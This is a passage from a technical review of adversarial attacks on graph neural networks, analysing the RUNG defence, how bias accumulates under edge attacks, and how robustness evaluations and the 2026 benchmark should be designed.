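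GARNET and HANG, which are not L1-based, lose accuracy similarly, falling from about 40% at a 100% budget to about 10% at 150%. A bias specific to L1 penalties cannot explain their drop, but a majority of misleading neighbours could, because it could defeat many kinds of model.

TWIRLS declines more gradually. It loses 47 points up to a 100% budget and only 15 in the next step. One likely reason is that its penalty for moving away from the node's original vector is squared, so the pull towards that vector grows with distance while the pull of each bad neighbour stays constant. Suppose that in the five-neighbour example the node's original value is 0, $\lambda=1$, and the neighbours' values stay fixed. With six bad neighbours the result is 1, whereas the plain median would be 8. With eight the result is 3, and it reaches 8 only with thirteen.

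Such a model does not break down suddenly at one half. Beyond that point, each further bad neighbour adds another constant shift, so the bias keeps accumulating. Hou and colleagues argue that under very large attacks, a model may be able to use the graph even beyond the breakdown point, because a node's own features provide information that an ordinary estimate of a mean lacks.

The variant with a threshold supports this reading. At a 50% budget, it is only two points more accurate than ordinary TWIRLS on Cora ML and equally accurate on Citeseer. At 150%, it is 23 points more accurate on Cora ML and 16 on Citeseer. Excluding distant neighbours helped most where most neighbours were bad, so a model that also relies on the node's own features does not necessarily fail in that case.

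### The decline before a majority

At a 50% budget, SoftMedian loses 17 points even though less than a third of the target's inputs are bad. That share is too small to cause breakdown at the target, but accumulated bias can explain the loss. The bias should also grow steeply as the share of bad inputs approaches one half, which fits the further 16-point loss between the 50% and 100% budgets.

However, an attacker can also change edges at the target's neighbours. A neighbour with only one other link needs just a few bad inputs to break down, and it then passes a badly distorted vector to the target. Some breakdown can therefore occur at budgets well below 100%. In models that use diffusion, the share of bad edges may also differ from the share of weight they carry.

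Deleting edges also shifts the estimate, without adding an outlier. In the five-neighbour example, deleting the neighbour at −1 moves the median to 0.25, the same distance as adding one at 8. Hou and colleagues report that almost all their attacks added edges, but Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacks on SoftMedian relied on deletions more than most.

Nor do the new neighbours have to be outliers. If the attacker in the example adds neighbours at 1.5 instead of 8, the results are:

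| Neighbours added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The median moves as far as before, which is now further than the mean. The median is more robust than the mean only when the bad neighbours are far away, but the attacker gains nothing by placing them further away until they make up half of all neighbours.

With soft weights, closer neighbours can do more damage than distant ones. Geisler and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 50 normally distributed points, replacing some with bad ones at a distance of 1,000 or 10. At a distance of 1,000, high-temperature versions of the Soft Medoid had less bias than the ordinary medoid, because they ignored the bad points and averaged the rest. At a distance of 10, they could have more bias than the ordinary medoid when there were many bad points.

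Evidence on real attacks is mixed. Geisler and colleagues examined one node under Nettack and found that the added neighbours formed a concentrated group of outliers. When these made up about a quarter of the inputs, the average already lay outside the region spanned by the clean ones. But Nettack does not account for robust aggregation, and the adaptive local attacks on SoftMedian favoured neighbours with more similar features. To the extent that attackers avoid outliers, the constant pull of distant neighbours does not cause the damage.

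The benefit of the L1 penalty also depends on the architecture. When Hou and colleagues put the same penalty into a GCN, the resulting model reached 69.7% accuracy on Cora ML under a global attack on 10% of the edges, compared with 74.3% for the direct L1 model and 69.6% for an ordinary GCN. They suggest that the GCN's transformation of the features in each layer changes the distances between nodes, so a neighbour that stands out in one layer may not stand out in the next.

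Global attacks do not separate the two explanations either. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora ML, or 253 edges, lowers SoftMedian's accuracy by 6.4 points. Each edge has two ends, and two bad inputs bring a node with one neighbour to the breakdown point, so the attacker could bring up to 253 nodes, or 10% of the graph, to that point. That would be enough to explain the whole loss. If attackers did this, nodes with few neighbours should fail first. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no preference for such nodes in their global attacks, which supports accumulated bias, though they averaged this result over all the models they tested.

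### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would use targets with many neighbours, say 20, so that the share of bad inputs rises in small steps. The attacker would be allowed only to add edges to the target, which rules out deletions and breakdown at its neighbours. After each added edge, the tester would record the share of the aggregation weight on bad neighbours, how far the target's vector has moved towards the wrong class, and whether the prediction has changed.

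The tester would run this adaptive attack on two versions of the same model, one with an L1 penalty and one that ignores neighbours beyond a certain distance. If the constant pull of outliers causes the early decline, the second version should be more accurate well before bad neighbours hold half the weight. If breakdown is the main cause, the two should perform about equally until that point, and the L1 version should then collapse. If the attacker succeeds mainly with neighbours that are not outliers, the two versions should decline together, because the distance threshold would not exclude those neighbours.

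The experiments by Hou and colleagues come close to this, but their attacker could also delete edges and change them elsewhere in the graph.

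## RUNG: pruning edges to remove the bias

An L1 penalty limits a distant neighbour's influence on a node but never removes it. Hou and colleagues designed RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, to remove that influence. Once the difference between two linked nodes reaches a threshold, RUNG gives the edge between them a weight of zero. In the designers' adaptive tests, it kept far more of its accuracy under large attacks than earlier defences did, but it is less clear whether the attack was strong enough.

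### A penalty that levels off

RUNG replaces the L1 penalty with the minimax concave penalty (MCP), which the statistician Cun-Hui Zhang proposed in 2010 for selecting variables. For a difference of size $y$ and a threshold $\gamma$, the penalty is

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases} y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

For small differences this is almost the same as the L1 penalty. It then rises more and more slowly, and is constant from $\gamma$ onwards. A neighbour's pull is the slope of the penalty, which is $1-y/\gamma$ below the threshold and zero above it. With $\gamma=3$, the three kinds of penalty compare as follows:

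| Distance to the neighbour | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull with a squared penalty | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Pull with an L1 penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull with the MCP | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier soft-thresholding example, the L1 penalty turned measurements of 0.6, 3 and 100 into 0, 2 and 99. The MCP with $\gamma=3$ turns them into 0, 3 and 100. It still removes the small value as noise but leaves the large ones unchanged.

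For a whole graph, Hou and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\rho_\gamma(y_{uv})+\lambda\sum_u\lVert h_u-h_u^{(0)}\rVert_2^2,\qquad y_{uv}=\left\lVert\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u}}-\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $h_u^{(0)}$ is again the MLP's output for node $u$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps nodes closer to these original vectors, so it means less smoothing here.

### From the penalty to a layer

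This problem is hard to solve directly because the penalty is not convex, so there can be several separate low points. RUNG therefore uses the same reweighting method as TWIRLS, but with a different weight for each edge. The weight is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $y^2$:

$$w_{uv}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2y_{uv}}-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right).$$

The edge weight is large for similar nodes and reaches zero at $y_{uv}=\gamma$, where RUNG in effect prunes the edge. The weight in the main text of the RUNG paper is twice as large, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

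For a single node, one layer computes

$$h_u^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_{v\in N(u)}w_{uv}\,h_v^{(k)}/\sqrt{d_ud_v}+\lambda h_u^{(0)}}{\sum_{v\in N(u)}w_{uv}/d_u+\lambda}.$$

If all of a node's edges have zero weight, both sums are zero and the result is $h_u^{(0)}$, the MLP's output. RUNG can therefore use only a node's own features where the graph looks unreliable, and still use the graph elsewhere.

A pruned edge can still do some harm because it counts towards the degree $d_u$, and a higher degree reduces the influence of the remaining neighbours relative to the node's own original vector. An attacker could use pruned edges to push a node towards the MLP's prediction, which does damage if that prediction is wrong.

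Other penalties in the same layer give familiar models. One is APPNP, an undefended GNN that runs an MLP and then repeatedly averages the output over neighbours, mixing in some of the original output each time.

| Penalty | Edge weight | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| $y^2$, with $\lambda=0$ | 1 | The aggregation step of a GCN |
| $y^2$, with $\lambda>0$ | 1 | APPNP |
| $y$ | $1/(2y)$ | The direct L1 model from the earlier tables |
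| MCP | $\max(0,\,1/(2y)-1/(2\gamma))$ | RUNG |

As $\gamma$ grows, RUNG approaches the direct L1 model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the threshold. Both use ten aggregation layers after the MLP.

#### The descent guarantee

Hou and colleagues proved that no layer can increase the total penalty. The argument has three steps:

1. At the current vectors, replace the penalty on each edge with $w_{uv}\,y_{uv}^2$ plus a constant. The constant makes the two equal at the current vectors, and the replacement is at least as large everywhere else.
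2. Show that the layer's update never increases the replacement.
3. Since the true total starts equal to the replacement and never exceeds it, the true total cannot have increased either.

With ordinary gradient steps, the second step holds only if the step size is below a limit that depends on the graph and changes from layer to layer. RUNG avoids this by using the denominator in the layer formula to set a separate step size for each node. This is a *quasi-Newton* method, which uses an easily computed approximation of the second derivatives.

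The first step works only if the edge weight never rises as $y$ grows. The two theorems in the paper require the weight to be "non-decreasing", which would exclude the MCP, because its weight falls to zero. The lemma behind them has the correct condition, "non-increasing", and the proof relies on it, so the error in the theorems' wording does not affect the method.

The guarantee covers optimisation but does not ensure security. After an attack, RUNG's layers reduce the total penalty on the attacked graph, which may still produce a wrong prediction. They may also settle at a local minimum rather than the global one.

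### The five-neighbour example with a threshold

In the earlier example, the node has genuine neighbours at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an attacker adds neighbours at 8. With $\gamma=3$, a search that starts at 0 stays there however many neighbours the attacker adds, because they are all beyond the threshold.

But 0 is not always the best answer by the model's own measure. Leaving out the node's original vector and the degree scaling for now, the total penalties are:

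| Neighbours added at 8 | Total penalty at 0 | Total penalty at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 5.58 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 7.08 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 8.58 | 7.50 |

With four added neighbours, the penalty is lower at 8, even though the genuine neighbours are still in the majority. The genuine neighbours are spread out, so they add 2.58 to the penalty even at their own centre, while the attacker's neighbours all sit at one point and add nothing there. The answer depends on where the search starts, because a search from 0 still ends at 0 and one from 8 ends at 8.

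RUNG starts from the MLP's output, so its robustness depends partly on how well the MLP can classify a node from the node's own features. If the MLP's output for a paper is near the wrong topic and more than $\gamma$ from the outputs for its genuine neighbours, RUNG prunes the genuine edges and the graph cannot correct the mistake. This cannot be the usual case, since RUNG reaches 84.6% accuracy on the clean Cora ML graph and an MLP reaches only 65.0%.

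The term for the original vector also helps. Hou and colleagues found that $\lambda$ near 1/9 almost always worked best. With that value, if the node's original value is 0, the term adds about 7.1 to the penalty at 8. The penalty then stays lowest at 0 until the attacker adds a ninth neighbour, long after the genuine ones have become a minority. A plain estimate of a mean lacks this protection. When more than half of the points in the designers' simulation were outliers, the MCP estimate moved to the centre of the outliers.

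#### Neighbours inside the threshold

An attacker who knows about the threshold can choose neighbours that stay within it. If the attacker adds neighbours at 1.5 instead of 8, all the inputs are close enough to pull:

| Neighbours added at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Lowest total penalty | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

With three or four added neighbours, the penalty is lowest at a point further from 0 than the median. As the estimate moves to the right, the genuine neighbours on the left get further away and pull on it less. The formula depends only on distance, so it weakens the pull of any distant neighbour, whether genuine or false.

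The word "unbiased" in RUNG's name therefore applies only to neighbours beyond the threshold. In 2020 a reviewer of the Soft Medoid paper by Geisler and colleagues similarly pointed out that a limit on extreme shifts does not show that small changes have small effects. RUNG stops the constant pull of distant neighbours, but does not guarantee that small changes among closer ones have small effects.

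The designers' measurements fit this. The nodes joined by attacked edges differed much less in RUNG than in the other models they compared, and attacks barely moved RUNG's aggregated vectors in total. Yet RUNG lost almost 20 points of accuracy under the largest global attack, so some vectors must have moved far enough to change class.

The problem is clearer in an injection attack, because the attacker chooses the new nodes' features and can place them inside the threshold. Hou and colleagues let an attacker add 100 nodes to Citeseer, with a degree limit of 200. RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%. This was much better than the direct L1 model (39.2%) and a GCN (28.1%), but well below the 67.7% that an MLP, which is immune to this attack because it ignores the new nodes, reached on Citeseer in the edge-attack tests.

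### Accuracy under adaptive attacks

The main tests ran PGD attacks on the defended model. The first table gives the percentage of target nodes classified correctly under local attacks, with attack budgets given as a share of the target's degree.

| Local attack | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML: RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Cora ML: direct L1 model | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
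| Cora ML: MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Citeseer: RUNG | 77.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Citeseer: direct L1 model | 80.0 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Citeseer: MLP | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The threshold greatly improves accuracy at large budgets. At a budget of 200% on Cora ML, RUNG classifies 69.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 14.0% for the direct L1 model. The benefit is uncertain at small budgets. On Citeseer, the direct L1 model is four to five percentage points more accurate than RUNG at budgets of 20% and 50%, but results vary by about as much between data splits.

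RUNG beats the MLP mainly on nodes that nobody has attacked. Its lead on Cora ML shrinks from 11.4 points to 2.7 when the attacker can change 20% of the target's edges. At 50% the two models are level, and beyond that RUNG is slightly worse. Averaged over all budgets up to 200%, RUNG scores 72%, the MLP 73% and SoftMedian 40%. RUNG is therefore a large improvement on the earlier defences, but a defender who expected attacks on particular nodes would gain little by using it instead of an MLP.

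Global attacks leave RUNG with a clearer advantage. The budgets below are shares of all edges, and the figures are accuracies in per cent over the test nodes:

| Global attack | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML: RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Cora ML: direct L1 model | 85.8 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| Cora ML: MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
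| Citeseer: RUNG | 74.3 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
| Citeseer: direct L1 model | 75.5 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 53.9 |
| Citeseer: MLP | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

On Cora ML, RUNG stays well above the MLP up to a budget of 20% and matches it at 40%, where the attacker has changed about 2,000 edges. On Citeseer, it matches the MLP at 20% and then drops slightly below it. At a budget of 5% on Cora ML, RUNG is only half a point better than the direct L1 model and 0.3 points better than SoftMedian. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is greater under large budgets. This is expected if bias accumulates, because a few added neighbours cause little bias for RUNG to remove.

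#### Choosing the threshold

A smaller $\gamma$ prunes more edges, including genuine ones. Hou and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 and chose the most robust one that reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. On Cora, values near 0.5 worked better once the attacker could change 20% or more of the edges, while larger values worked better against small attacks. They kept $\gamma$ at 3 for every attack budget because a defender does not know in advance how large an attack will be.

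#### Larger graphs, poisoning and adversarial training

On the arXiv network, Hou and colleagues used PR-BCD instead of PGD. Changing 10% of the edges reduced RUNG's accuracy from 70.2% to 61.2%. Under the same attack, the direct L1 model had an accuracy of 49.6% and SoftMedian 50.1%. With 1% of the edges changed, RUNG and the direct L1 model were nearly equal, at 65.2% and 65.5%.

Under poisoning, RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML was within one percentage point of the evasion results at every budget. On Citeseer, its accuracy was 69.7% with 40% of the edges poisoned, compared with 65.3% under evasion. The paper's description of the attack covers only a model with fixed weights and does not mention meta-gradients. If the poisoning test reused edges from an evasion attack, it was probably weak.

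Adversarial training improved RUNG further. On Cora ML, it raised accuracy from 71.8% to 77.3% at an attack budget of 20%, and from 65.1% to 69.1% at 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. Hou and colleagues followed an earlier training method and do not mention an inductive split. If the test nodes were already in the training graph, part of this gain could come from memorising the clean graph.

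### Why the weighting is weaker inside a GCN

RUNG runs its MLP first and only then combines neighbours, so no learned transformation comes between the aggregation layers. A GCN transforms the features in every layer. Hou and colleagues put the MCP weights into a GCN to see whether this mattered:

| Global attack on 40% of edges | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| RUNG | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| GCN with MCP weights | 56.5 | 53.1 |
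| GCN with L1 weights | 53.5 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary GCN | 48.4 | 41.2 |

RUNG's edge weights still help in a GCN, but much less, probably because an edge pruned in one layer may be kept in the next. The correlation between linked nodes' distances in different layers was about a quarter as high in a GCN as in APPNP, whose structure RUNG shares. Using different thresholds in different layers of the GCN did not help much.

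The GCN version also lacks the term for the node's original vector, so when it prunes most of a node's edges, it cannot fall back on an MLP's output as RUNG does.

### Was the attack strong enough?

These accuracies are upper bounds on RUNG's robustness, and how tight they are depends on how well PGD searched for damaging edges. It seems to have searched reasonably well, because the adaptive attack did more damage than attacks transferred from any of the other models, including separately trained copies of RUNG. With 40% of the edges in Citeseer changed, an attack transferred from a GCN lowered RUNG's accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the adaptive attack lowered it by 9.

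PGD can also defeat a model that prunes edges. The version of TWIRLS with a threshold correctly classified only 40.7% of the Cora ML targets at a local budget of 200%. RUNG's accuracy levels off close to the MLP's, as expected from its design.

Pruning is the main reason for doubt. An edge beyond the threshold has zero weight, and the gradient of that weight is also zero. The attacker's gradient therefore reflects only how the edge would affect the node's degree, not the effect it could have if it came within the threshold.

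Suppose a node is at 0, $\gamma$ is 3 and an attacker considers adding a neighbour at 4. This neighbour has no pull on its own. If other added neighbours first move the node past 1, the distance drops below 3 and the neighbour at 4 begins to pull too. PGD can find this only if it has already chosen the edges that move the node. The attacked edges in RUNG mostly joined similar nodes, but a gradient attack would tend to pick such edges even if better combinations existed beyond the threshold.

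The appendix on RUNG's attack describes ordinary PGD, without a change like the one Mujkanovic and colleagues made to GNNGuard's cut-off. A tester could start the search with a large $\gamma$, which gives nearly every edge a gradient, and gradually lower $\gamma$ to 3. Greedy Brute Force or an evolutionary search would not need gradients. Hou and colleagues don't report either kind of test or any certificates.

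Two of the results could reflect either a robust model or a weak attack. On arXiv, RUNG's accuracy fell 5 points when the attacker changed the first 1% of edges, and only 4 more as the budget rose to 10%. On Cora, RUNG with a threshold $\gamma$ near 0.5 kept more than 70% accuracy even when the attacker changed at least half of the edges. A low threshold may protect the model from most false edges, but it also leaves PGD with fewer useful gradients.

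In Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, RUNG was the second most robust defence on the homophilous graphs, after GNNGuard. Attacks that changed one edge per target succeeded on 18.8% of targets on average, and those that changed five succeeded on 33.2%. These averages cover only Cora and Citeseer, because RUNG exceeded the benchmark's computing limits on PubMed. The benchmark excluded attacks designed for a particular defence, so it does not resolve the doubt about pruned edges. GNNGuard, its top-ranked defence, was only 2.0% accurate in Hou and colleagues' adaptive local tests at a budget of 200%.

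RUNG did worse than an undefended GCN against the benchmark's simple gradient-free baseline. With one edge, the baseline fooled RUNG on 22.8% of targets in Cora and 23.3% in Citeseer, compared with 13.2% and 15.2% for the GCN. It also did more damage to RUNG than any of the optimised one-edge evasion attacks, which the benchmark computed on other models. The results varied widely between runs, and each model had its own set of targets. Ngo and colleagues also tuned every model for accuracy on clean data, which may have favoured a higher threshold than RUNG's designers would have chosen.

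RUNG was the best defence on two heterophilous graphs, networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes. One-edge evasion attacks fooled it on fewer than 3% of targets, while the most damaging of these attacks fooled a GCN on more than 60%. When the attacker changed the graph before training, the rates for RUNG rose to between 6% and 21%. Low rates on such graphs can mean that a model has stopped using the edges. On one of the two graphs, GNNGuard pruned every edge and no attack changed any of its predictions.

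## What a robustness evaluation should require

A better test would have exposed most of the broken defences before anyone relied on them. Each failure suggests something an evaluation should include.

### Attacking the complete defence

The attacker has to know how the defence works. When Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge, robustness scores fell by 40% on average. The tester may use a simplified model to search for edges to change, but has to measure the damage from those changes on the complete defence.

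If a defence edits the graph, the attacker's changes also have to go through the editing. Let $D$ be the editing step and $f_\theta$ the classifier that follows it. For evasion, the attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{A':\ \lVert A'-A\rVert_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(D(A'),X),\,y\big).$$

A tester can easily bypass the defence by mistake, for example by using it to edit the clean graph once and then adding the attacker's edges to the result, $D(A)$. The defence then cannot remove those edges, so the test doesn't measure whether an attack can get past it.

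### Keeping the strongest of several attacks

A vulnerable model can look robust if it is tested with only one attack. Ngo and colleagues changed one edge per target on Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, and measured how often an undefended GCN then misclassified the target. Nettack succeeded on 3% of targets, while FGA, a much simpler attack, succeeded on 62%.

No single attack was always the strongest. Against GNNGuard, the most damaging attack was usually SGA on Cora, Nettack on Citeseer and PR-BCD on PubMed. SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target. The tester therefore has to run several attacks and, for each budget, keep the lowest accuracy found at that budget or any smaller one, because an attacker allowed to change ten edges can choose to change only five.

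Averaging over attacks, as Ngo and colleagues do when they rank defences, can hide a serious weakness. Adding one weak attack to the average makes every defence look better. In local tests, even the strongest single attack's success rate can understate the danger, because an attacker can use a different method for each target. Suppose one attack fools targets 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools targets 21 to 50. Each succeeds on 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 50%.

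### Tuned models and the MLP line

A fair comparison can tune models for either clean accuracy or robustness, as long as every model gets the same treatment and the tester chooses the settings without looking at the test nodes. Tuning for clean accuracy shows how robust a model is when its user never thinks about attacks, while tuning for robustness shows what the design can achieve. Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned every model, including the GCN, to be more robust to adaptive attacks without changing its clean accuracy. Ngo and colleagues tuned for clean accuracy instead, which changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average compared with fixed settings.

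Every results table for edge attacks should include an MLP's accuracy, because a model can withstand these attacks by ignoring the graph. GNNGuard did this on Chameleon by pruning every edge, and without the MLP for comparison, its result would look like a successful defence.

### Whole curves, several splits and several graphs

A result at one attack budget may not hold at another. With one changed edge per target, the attacks in the 2026 benchmark made undefended models misclassify 34% of targets in heterophilous graphs and 28% in homophilous ones. With five, the order reversed, to 47% in heterophilous graphs and 52% in homophilous ones. The ranking of two defences can also reverse as the budget changes, so a tester should report results across the full range of budgets, starting from the clean graph.

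The attack budget should also be measured in a unit that the defence cannot alter. In one experiment, *RGDM*, which adds generated nodes and edges to a graph, added 785 edges to Citeseer. This reduced the measured size of an attack from 25% of the edges to 20.6%, although all of the attacker's edges were still there. The paper acknowledges that only the denominator changed, and its adaptive test fixes the number of edge flips instead of the percentage.

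An evaluation needs several random splits because many claimed improvements are smaller than the variation between runs. *RGDM* handles this variation well in its main tests by giving the same attacked graph to a classifier with and without the new defence. On Cora, the accuracy of both versions varied by more than a percentage point between runs, but the difference between them was 1.3 points with a standard deviation of only 0.3. However, a shared graph cannot be the worst case for both models, so this design suits transfer tests better than adaptive ones.

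An evaluation needs several datasets because a defence can do well on one graph and not on another. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but not on Cora ML. Attacks vary even more in how well they work on different graphs. Of the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues ran on undefended models, Nettack was the strongest on homophilous graphs but the second weakest on heterophilous ones.

If a defence uses adversarial training or self-training, the evaluation must exclude the test nodes from the training graph, so that the model cannot pass by memorising that graph. The evaluation should also compare the defence with an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels.

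### Graphs that broke other defences

Testers can start with existing attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the Cora ML graphs altered by the strongest global attacks on eight models (the seven defences and the GCN) and tested each graph on all the other models. They did this for both evasion and poisoning, and the attack designed for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of the 16 cases.

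However, borrowed graphs often came close. For many defences, the graphs made for another model, or for several others together, were already a strong attack, and those made for ProGNN transferred especially well. The usual practice of borrowing only from an ordinary GCN therefore looks unnecessarily weak, since a tester can borrow from other defences with the same effort.

The published collection of these graphs serves as a unit test, a quick check that a new defence must pass before closer examination. The tester runs the defence on each graph, keeps the lowest accuracy at each budget and compares the result with the GCN's own worst case. A defence that fails is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues illustrate this with SVD-GCN. If someone had invented it after the others and tested it on all the graphs except those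 made for it, it would have partly passed. The attack designed for SVD-GCN reduced its robustness score on Cora ML to below 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That attack relies on edges to nodes with very high degrees, which offered little advantage in attacks on the other models.

A public collection of graphs also becomes less useful as a test as designers adjust their defences until they pass. Adjusting a defence this way fits it to those particular graphs, so passing is weak evidence that it withstands other changes within the same budget.

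### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is the largest attempt so far to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. It covers seven attacks, nine defences, four undefended models and six graphs. It took 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 were used to choose the models' settings.

This effort was a response to shortcomings in the original attack papers' evaluations. According to Ngo and colleagues, the evaluation of Nettack covered a single GNN and gave no standard deviations. The evaluation of PR-BCD used fixed settings for all data splits, and that of GOttack, a more recent attack, did not use different splits.

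#### Which nodes the tester attacks

Most local tests follow the Nettack paper's convention of attacking ten nodes that the model classifies correctly with the largest margins, ten with the smallest, and 20 random ones. Nodes with many neighbours are rare in citation networks, so few of them are targeted. Ngo and colleagues chose 50 targets per run, including ten with the highest degrees and ten with the lowest. This reduced the attacks' success rates on undefended models by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 23 points for one-edge attacks against a GCN on PubMed.

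The number of neighbours matters a great deal. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified, averaged over four undefended models and three of the strongest attacks:

| Number of neighbours | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88 | 79 | 61 | 50 | 29 | 6 |
| Citeseer | 84 | 71 | 47 | 31 | 12 | 0 |

This pattern comes partly from the benchmark's attack budget, which is one to five edges whatever the target's degree. Five edges can outweigh a node's only neighbour, but not 14 neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead chose equal numbers of targets from six degree groups, from one neighbour up to between 15 and 25, and set the budget as a share of each target's degree. Under this budget, well-connected nodes were usually no harder to attack successfully than others. The appropriate budget depends on whether an attacker pays for each edge or has to stay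 inconspicuous relative to the node's normal activity.

#### A baseline without gradients

The benchmark's simple baseline, called L1D-RND, needs no trained model. For each change, the attacker flips a coin:

1. On heads, draw a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target, and link the target to the one with the highest degree.
2. On tails, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours, and delete the edge to the one whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total size.

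L1D-RND takes 0.17 seconds to attack 50 targets on Cora with one edge each, while PR-BCD takes 159 seconds. L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on undefended models in homophilous graphs, but the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings on defended ones. It gave the best result in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are designed for an attacker who optimises, and handle other changes less well. The hub edges seem to account for much of the attack's strength, since a version that only adds edges was often as strong as the full attack. L1D-RND also ranked second against GARNET, which, like SVD-GCN, keeps the main patterns of the adjacency matrix. Edges to hubs are the ones that pass SVD-GCN's low-rank filter, so GARNET may share part of that weakness.

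This result casts doubt on evaluations that rely on transferred attacks. If an almost random method damages a defence more than six optimised attacks do, the optimised attacks fall well short of the worst case for that defence.

#### PR-BCD with and without knowledge of the defence

With one changed edge per target on Cora, PR-BCD misled the GCN on 32.1% of targets and GNNGuard on only 8.1%, but Ngo and colleagues had computed the edges on a separately trained GCN. Their check with PR-BCD run directly on defended models, which found only marginal differences, covers just two defences, ElasticGNN and RGCN, with one to five changed edges per target. Neither GNNGuard nor RUNG, the benchmark's two most robust defences on homophilous graphs, was included. The table shows the percentage of Cora targets misclassified under evasion:

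| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticGNN, transferred | 24.7 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| ElasticGNN, direct | 24.8 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| RGCN, transferred | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| RGCN, direct | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

On RGCN, the transferred attack did more damage at every budget, by almost nine points with two edges. (One caption in the paper swaps the two labels, so the table follows the definition in the main text.) A direct attack with full access to the model could have used the same edges as the transferred one, so its search must have missed them. The similar numbers are therefore further evidence that an unmodified gradient attack can be weak, not that knowledge of the defence is useless to an attacker.

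### The dispute over realism

Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, and describe full access to a model as a strong but often unrealistic assumption. Mujkanovic and colleagues call adaptive attacks the gold standard, although they agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the questions are separate:

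| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attacks prepared on an undefended GCN | How much damage does an attacker do who has the data but does not expect this defence? |
| Attacks designed for the defended model | How much damage can an attacker do at this budget, at the least? |
| Certificates | How much damage is impossible at this budget? |

A company that wants to know what ordinary fraudsters will achieve next month has good reason to test a defence against attacks designed without knowledge of it. If the fraudsters prepare their attacks on a GCN, GNNGuard may cut their success rate to a quarter, but that result stops being useful once they find out about the defence.

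The benchmark also withholds little from the attacker, who already has the whole graph, the features and the training labels, and uses them to train a GCN as a substitute. This attacker could just as easily train a copy of GNNGuard, since its code is public. The defender's only protection is that the attacker has not guessed which defence is running. An attacker who is unsure could train copies of several likely defences and look for edges that work against all of them.

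Another reason to assume a well-informed attacker, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, is that a model that withstands one is less likely to have weaknesses left for others to find. The defender can then hope to avoid an arms race. Surviving an uninformed attacker gives no assurance about an informed one, so a paper that reports only transferred attacks should limit its claim to attackers who do not know the defence.

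#### Limits on changes at each node

Realism depends on what the attacker may change as well as what the attacker knows. A limit on changes at each node, like the one Gosch and colleagues set in LR-BCD, stops an attacker from rewiring whole neighbourhoods. But it also protects every node with one neighbour, and these nodes were the easiest to fool in the 2026 benchmark. In many applications, an attacker could plausibly add a single false link to a new account.

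A robustness evaluation should report accuracy under both a purely global budget and local limits. The global budget tests how well the model performs when an attacker can concentrate changes anywhere in the graph, and the local limits test how well it performs when most of each node's neighbourhood stays genuine. Separate figures for nodes with one neighbour, a few and many would show whether one group accounts for the result.

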